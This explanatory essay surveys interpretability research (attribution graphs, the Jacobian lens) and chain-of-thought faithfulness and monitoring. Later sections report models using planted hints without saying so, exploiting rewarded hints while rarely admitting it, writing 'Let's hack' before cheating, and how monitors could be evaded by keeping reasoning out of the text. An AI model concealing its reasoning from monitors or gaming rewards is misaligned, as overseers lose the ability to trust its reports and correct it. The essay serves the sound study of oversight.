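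The graphs also include only active features, although an inactive one may be just as important. Claude has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, suppresses them. To explain why Claude invents a fact about someone else, a researcher may need to know what kept these features inactive. But the graph leaves inactive features out, so the researcher must already suspect that they matter.

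Features can be too specific as well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to divide such concepts even more finely. Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues repeatedly mislabelled the addition features when they relied on ordinary text alone. They thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding 6 and 9. They caught these mistakes because they could test every sum, but no such exhaustive test is possible for features concerning, say, harmful requests.

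Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outside researchers produce these graphs for models whose weights are public. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, later published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two smaller groups. These replications make it less likely that the graphs reflect some peculiarity of Claude, but the other groups' graphs have similar gaps if they are built the same way.

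### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported results from a different method, which reads words directly from a model's activations. They call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations would change the model's final vectors, at the same token and at later ones. They then average this over 1,000 prompts:

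J = average of (change in a final vector ÷ change in the layer's vector)

Here J is a table of numbers because each vector has many components. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, then converting the result into token scores as the model normally does with its final vector, gives a ranked list of words. The activations would tend to make the model produce these words across many contexts, not just the current one.

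Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and confirmed their key results on two other models. In one test, they told a model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Midway through the word "crookedly", the lens produced the intermediate step, "nine", at one stage of the network and the answer, "seven", at a later one, before switching to the rest of the word. Neither number appeared in the copied text, so someone who saw only the output would not have known about the calculation.

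Researchers checked that words that appeared in the lens could affect what Claude said. When they asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. After they replaced the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude said "Rugby".

Only a small part of the activity can be read this way. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the combinations of a few of these word vectors, usually no more than 25, and find that it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations. To test whether the rest could have the same effect on the model's answers, they split its representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then swapped one concept for another, as they had with the sports. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials.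 Swapping the outside part did so in only 5%, although that part contained about 93% of the variation.

The model still uses information outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to continue the passage, it produced an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked which part of speech would come next. So the model can apply a grammatical rule without representing it in this readable form. If the lookup features Claude uses for addition are also outside the J-space, that may explain why it misdescribes how it adds.

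Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a neuroscience theory in which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. When they suppress the J-space, the model remains fluent but struggles with more complex internal reasoning. The J-space, the small part that can be read, therefore seems to matter most for the reasoning that people would most like to follow.

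The lens can directly identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Its list of words also shows less than an attribution graph about how one step causes the next. Someone who saw "nine" followed by "seven" would know what the model had calculated, but not how it squared 3 or subtracted 2. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect and incomplete. Some outside researchers have examined the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the results from the viewpoint of neuroscience in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and Anthropic's researchers revised the report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

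### Two forecasts

Amodei and his critics published their forecasts in the spring of 2025, before the work on the J-space. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that these systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares training a model to growing a plant, where people set the conditions but don't design the exact shape. Yet he thinks people can learn what mechanisms have grown inside a model. He predicted that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

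Amodei's evidence includes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei is more confident in the direction of the research than in its speed relative to AI progress, and he worries that very powerful models might arrive first.

In an AI Frontiers essay published a month after Amodei's, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is probably the wrong approach. They think that large models are complex systems, like weather, living things and minds, with huge numbers of weakly connected parts. Scientists do not predict the weather by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, whereas a paragraph that a person can keep in mind fills about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If a paragraph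 could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. A summary that leaves out rare cases would also miss those where safety is most at stake.

Like Lillicrap and Kording's argument, this one is about summarizing the whole model, not explaining one answer. The account of 36 + 59 fits into a paragraph because it leaves out nearly everything else Claude can do. But the point about rare cases is a good one, because even in addition, the simplest version of the account predicted 92 where Claude answered 91. On a less orderly task, people might not notice such an error.

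Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's past results. In 2021, researchers found what seemed to be a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. In 2023, Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in a single task, but those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

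Their most recent example is the decision by DeepMind's interpretability team to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team had tested whether the autoencoders' features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, did better and need much less computation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published at a 2025 machine-learning conference, also found that autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple methods.

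These results count against using autoencoders as detectors, but they are less informative about whether researchers can trace reasoning. Someone who trains a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for, and a probe for harmful intent doesn't explain how the model uses that information. Lindsey and colleagues agree that simple tools may be enough to test a hypothesis, but they expect thinking of the right one will often be harder. For example, few people would have guessed that Claude uses one feature for both sums and citations.

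The list of failures in the AI Frontiers essay also leaves out attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published two months earlier, so the claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" seems too strong. But the graphs rely on features much like those of sparse autoencoders, so they may share some of the same weaknesses.

The two forecasts could both be right. A doctor can find a tumour with an MRI scan without knowing how the brain produces a sentence, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that such a scan cannot trace thoughts neuron by neuron. They favour studying patterns across many neurons, and they cite work that has used such patterns to make models more honest or to remove dangerous knowledge. The Jacobian lens resembles this approach in looking for directions associated with words instead of starting from individual neurons. If the lens continues to work, Amodei could be right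 that people will be able to read much of what matters in a model, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could be right that nobody will do it by mapping every part.

### Settling for part of the explanation

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the network that adds on a circle, now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He once hoped researchers would completely reverse-engineer large models but has given up that goal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025, he described himself as a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. He wants researchers to combine several imperfect methods. In interviewer Rob Wiblin's summary, finding 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should be enough to help people "muddle through".

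How useful this would be depends on the question. Suppose a dangerous plan involved five concepts, and researchers had a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They would almost certainly find at least one, which might be enough to raise the alarm. But they would find all five only about 59% of the time (0.9^5), so they would often be unable to explain the plan. If missing one concept made them more likely to miss the others, they would also be less likely to find at least one.

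*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the DeepMind team published at the end of 2025, turns this attitude into a research policy. The team recommends choosing a measurable task connected to safety and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model, probing it or reading its chain of thought. Nanda gives an example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025): in Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, directly adjusting the model's activations worked better than more complicated methods.

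A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to know in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. This is a fair criticism of any plan that funds only research with an obvious use. The DeepMind team leaves room for curiosity-driven work, but wants researchers to limit the time they spend on it and check the results on a practical task. Dropping full understanding as a goal is not evidence that full understanding cannot be achieved.

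### What a full account would have to predict

The graphs also provide a way to measure how much remains to be explained. Ameisen and colleagues say researchers should ideally be able to predict how changing any feature, at any layer, would affect any other. With 30 million features, this means hundreds of trillions of pairs, before counting the different contexts in which they might interact. An account would also have to cover attention, inactive features and whatever is now hidden in the correction terms. ARC would require still more, since it wants to deduce a model's accuracy from its weights.

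Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement model by making the same changes in it and in the original model, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean exactly the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4 (0 would be a perfect match). The errors grew considerably over further layers. Predictions of an effect's direction got gradually worse, while predictions of its size could become very wrong. So even on a single prompt, where the replacement model's output matches the original's exactly, it may produce that output differently.

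This matters for safety because, according to Lindsey and colleagues, their method could easily miss an important computation, so finding nothing wrong in a graph should make people only slightly more confident in a model. The method is better at explaining an answer that somebody is already interested in. When it works, an experienced researcher can usually understand the overall picture in an hour or two, not counting the experiments to check it.

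Some of the gaps look easier to close than others. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed to simplify the calculation, and they suggest ways to include it. They also hope that arranging features in a hierarchy, with general concepts above specific ones, will reduce near-duplicates. The size of the graphs may be a more lasting problem. Lindsey and colleagues found that, even in fairly simple contexts, only an "overwhelmingly large" graph seems able to describe the mechanism faithfully. If better tools make the graphs much smaller without making them less accurate, much of this complexity came from the tools. If they don't, that would support the permanence reading for complete accounts of a model. It would not support it for every answer the model gives, since researchers can already explain a good part of how Claude adds 36 and 59.

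## Whether a model's written reasoning opens the box

Researchers needed special tools to find out how Claude adds 36 and 59, but anyone can ask a chatbot to explain its answer, and reasoning models often write pages of text before they answer. A small network that classifies photographs of moles outputs only a diagnosis. If the text shows how a language model reached its answer, ChatGPT could be less of a black box than a network a millionth of its size.

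In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) call open reasoning models transparent and describe written reasoning as a solution to the black box problem. They gave DeepSeek R1, a model that displays its chain of thought, 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It answered 93 correctly, and a clinician who read its reasoning could identify a likely mistake behind each wrong answer. For a patient with a blocked artery in the leg, for example, the model chose surgery without first giving the heparin that was needed.

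But the clinician compared the text with good medical practice, not with anything inside the model. A sound argument for a diagnosis may not be what produced the diagnosis. In one of the seven errors, the text reached the correct answer, option A, but the model then answered B.

### Text as working memory

A stronger argument for transparency comes from the way transformers work. Within one pass, information moves from lower layers to higher ones. An attention layer can fetch information from earlier tokens, but only what the layers below it computed. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that the higher layers' results can get back to the lower layers only as written tokens, which the model takes as input for its next pass. Because one pass has a fixed number of layers, a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the text, which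 they compare to working memory.

Writing out steps does seem to help a model get the right answer. Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?* gives an example from early research on chain-of-thought prompting, which a team at Google introduced in 2022. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, a model first answered 27. After the researchers showed it a similar problem with the working written out, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

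Even so, a model may not always rely on the text it writes to reach its answer. Suppose somebody asks a model to start with 3, multiply by 7, keep only the last digit, and repeat this 40 times. The model writes 1, 7, 9, 3, 1, 7, 9, 3 and so on, and answers 3. It may have calculated each digit from the one before. But the digits repeat every four steps, and 40 is a multiple of 4, so the model might have recognised the pattern and worked out the answer before it wrote anything. The text would look the same either way. Korbak and colleagues' argument applies only to tasks that have no such shortcut, or none that the model has learned.

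Even when a model relies on its written reasoning to reach an answer, the text leaves out much of the computation. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* describes a thought experiment from researchers at Bar-Ilan University. A person solving a problem at a blackboard loses all memory every ten seconds and can write down just one word before each interruption. The words help the person solve the problem but don't record the thinking that produced them. The comparison somewhat understates a transformer's memory, because its attention layers keep some access to earlier calculations. Still, each written digit in the multiplication example comes from a full pass through the network, and a reader can't tell from the "9" how the model multiplied 7 by 7.

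Whether written reasoning helped cause the answer is a separate question from whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer. A model could solve a problem in one pass and then correctly describe its method, and that description would be faithful even though it didn't help cause the answer. When Claude described carrying the 1, its explanation didn't help cause the answer and didn't match how Claude had computed it.

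### Planted hints

Researchers usually can't see directly how a model reaches its answer, so they often test whether its written reasoning is faithful by introducing a known influence on the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In a 2023 experiment, also described in Scientific American, Sam Bowman and others showed models a series of multiple-choice questions whose answer was always A. They then asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the 18" was a plausible sentence. It is, because Rooney is a footballer and the 18-yard box is part of a football pitch. The model answered correctly without the earlier questions, but after seeing them it chose A, "implausible", and wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. Models in the experiment almost never mentioned that the earlier answers had all been A.

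Those models were not trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and others, 2025) used a similar design on models that were:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a suggestion from the user or a note in the question's metadata.
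3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The texts that left it out tended to be longer, so length is not evidence of candour. Chen and others also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models exploited them more, but their text mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

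Both of those models date from early 2025. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six types of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, but model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. This is evidence against the view that larger models' written reasoning is less trustworthy simply because they are larger.

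These percentages are less precise than they look because they depend on how researchers classify the text and which hints they use. If a chain of thought reads "the metadata suggests C, but let me work it out" and then arrives at C, researchers have to judge whether it acknowledges the hint's influence. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For one type of hint, the average rate across Young's models was 35.5%. He also cites an experiment in which DeepSeek R1's text mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

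If a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its written reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. As TecnoAndroid notes, this doesn't show an intention to deceive. It also doesn't show that the rest of the text is false. Hints are an especially hard case for written reasoning, because a model can easily choose the suggested option within one pass and doesn't need to write the hint down.

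*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine and when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube. If it supports each answer with a different argument, at least one of those arguments probably didn't determine the answer. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

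### Changing a written step

Researchers can test whether the text causes the answer by altering the text. In the multiplication example, they could change the third digit from 9 to 5 and let the model continue. Because 5 × 7 is 35, every later digit should be 5. A model that works from its text will answer 5, while one that relies on the four-step pattern will still answer 3.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from 2024, had answered correctly. They altered one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue from there.

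| Type of question | Correct answers without interference | Wrong answers after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu changed numbers and operations in the maths problems but inserted false statements in the others. They therefore tried the missing combinations. False statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on school maths, while changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. So the difficulty of the task seems to matter much more than the type of change, as we would expect from the working-memory argument.

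Jia and Mu's conclusion that on easy tasks the model ignores its written reasoning, making the text useless to someone monitoring it, seems too strong. A model that still answers correctly after a step is altered may have detected the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu used another language model to distinguish correcting the change from ignoring it, and the share it classed as ignoring ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. Written reasoning can also describe how the model reached an answer accurately even if the model didn't need the text to get there. If a model solves an easy problem in one pass by subtracting 20 and adding 6, a text with those two steps is correct even if altering it has no effect.

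Altering text can also mislead in the other direction. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared this test with one that changes the model's activations. Each change should produce a particular new answer. For example, replacing "Texas" with "California" should produce "Sacramento". On the same items, the text test scored 88.2%, 11.4 percentage points higher than the activation test. The gap was as large as 20 points for the easiest items. One possible reason is that a model may follow an altered sentence simply because the sentence is in the text, even though the original played no part in its first answer.

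They also found a big difference between two models from the same family. Qwen3-4B's score stayed fairly level as the problems got longer, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored only 54.8% overall and fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step problems. The larger model's text was the better guide in this case. Older experiments by Lanham and others, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites, suggested that larger models' text might be less faithful, so there is no simple rule about size. The smaller model's result also complicates Jia and Mu's finding. More steps should make a model depend more on its text, but that only helps if the model can use the text properly.

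### Comparing the text with the inside

None of these tests requires knowing the learned algorithm, but some researchers now compare a model's written reasoning with what they can read from its activations. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses the J-space, the small part of a model's activity that researchers can read as words. It compares how these internal words and the written words change as the model writes. The two changed in more similar ways when the reasoning was faithful, particularly towards the end.

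Similar paths aren't proof, because the same concepts may be active without affecting the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that were active both when a model wrote out its reasoning and when it answered directly. They then removed the shared concepts and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. They found that overlap in active concepts was not a reliable sign that the shared concepts drove the answer. The effect of removing them varied a lot between layers and was greatest in the middle-to-late ones.

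A more direct question is whether a model can report its internal state when asked. Young cites research by Kadavath and others in which language models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. This ability is useful, but it doesn't require access to the model's own workings. A student can know from her past marks that she is bad at chemistry, without observing how she does chemistry.

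A better experiment changes the model's internal state and checks whether its report changes too. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one sport for another in Claude's activations, and its answer changed to match. Such swaps often worked inside the J-space but rarely outside it, so some of Claude's reports depend on the state they describe, but Claude seems unable to report most of its activity. Naming a sport it has just been told to think of is also much easier than explaining how it arrived at an answer.

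### Reading the text for warnings

A chain of thought can be valuable evidence even if it leaves out many of the model's reasons. Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, want developers to monitor it by having an automated system read the text and flag signs of misbehavior. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating on tasks.

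Monitoring a model's written reasoning may work for two reasons. The model may need to write its reasoning down because the task is too long for one pass, or it may just tend to. Only the need offers much protection, since training could remove the tendency. Even when the model needs to write, only some of its reasoning is guaranteed to be in the text. It might write the harmless part and do the rest internally, or it might use words in ways people can't understand, though pre-training on human writing makes ordinary usage likely. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore much weaker evidence than an incriminating one.

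They also warn that the opportunity is fragile. If developers reward a model for text that looks good, the text may get better without the underlying reasoning improving. New architectures that pass internal vectors instead of words from step to step might not have to write down any of their reasoning, in which case the change in architecture alone would make a model harder to follow.

It is difficult to measure how well a model's written reasoning reveals its actual process. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A text could score well on both and still describe the wrong process, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 probably would. For this reason, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* compares the steps that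 look important to a reader with those that actually affect the answer. It also cites work finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

OpenAI researchers have published tests that come closer to checking a known fact about the process. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three types:

- An intervention test changes something in the model's input, as a hint does, and asks whether a monitor can infer from the text why the behavior changed.
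- A process test uses problems that have only a few possible routes to a solution, and asks which route the text reveals.
- An outcome-property test uses questions whose answers have some known property, and asks whether the text shows the model making use of it.

The process test seems particularly helpful. If the only ways into a town are two bridges, any correct route must use one of them, so the monitor has a definite claim to look for. But the test works best when the model can't find the route without writing out its reasoning.

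OpenAI has also measured whether models can change their chain of thought on request. A model that can't do this would presumably have difficulty keeping something out of the text. The models OpenAI tested had little control over their chain of thought. Larger models had somewhat more, but control decreased when models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, the training that rewards correct answers.

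Newer results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. It also finds that models which predict text better after pre-training can solve more without writing anything down, and that some changes to the architecture have the same effect. The researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable, though they admit that both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. The earlier result also shows that reinforcement learning does not always change control in the same direction. But the finding about pre-training follows naturally from the working-memory argument, because a model that can do more in a single pass needs the text less. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and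 its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that it is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What users see

Most of this research concerns the raw chain of thought, which many people never see. DeepSeek R1 displays it, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 kept theirs hidden, as Moëll and colleagues noted in 2025. Some products show a summary instead. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, the reader can't tell whether the hint was missing from the raw chain of thought or was dropped when it was summarized.

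People who read only the final answer may miss even more. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the raw reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. But answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning before them, so some of the difference may simply come from condensing.

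Asking a chatbot to write out its steps does not solve this. Moëll and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o to put its reasoning between special tags, and a physician judged six of the seven texts to be good medical reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues point out that when a model has no reasoning training, such text is part of its ordinary output, which training has pushed to look helpful and harmless. Training usually puts less of this pressure on a reasoning model's raw reasoning text, because developers reward the final answer and not the steps.

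The patient's doctor in Moëll and colleagues' study would have benefited from seeing the model's raw reasoning, which argued for A before the model answered B. But if companies showed everyone this text, they would have a reason to train it to look respectable, which might make it less informative. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to publish it.

Written reasoning reveals the most about a model's internal process when a task needs a long series of dependent steps and the model can't get the right answer without writing them down. A researcher can check whether the model needs to write the steps down by asking for the answer alone. She can then alter a step and see whether the later steps and the answer change as the text implies. If she has the weights, she can also make the corresponding change in the activations. If the model passes these tests, the text is good evidence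 of which intermediate results it used, though not of how it calculated each one or what else influenced it. For a short sum, a remembered fact or a choice between four options, the text is only a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. A user who suspects that her own opinion swayed the answer would learn more by asking again without stating it than by reading the explanation.
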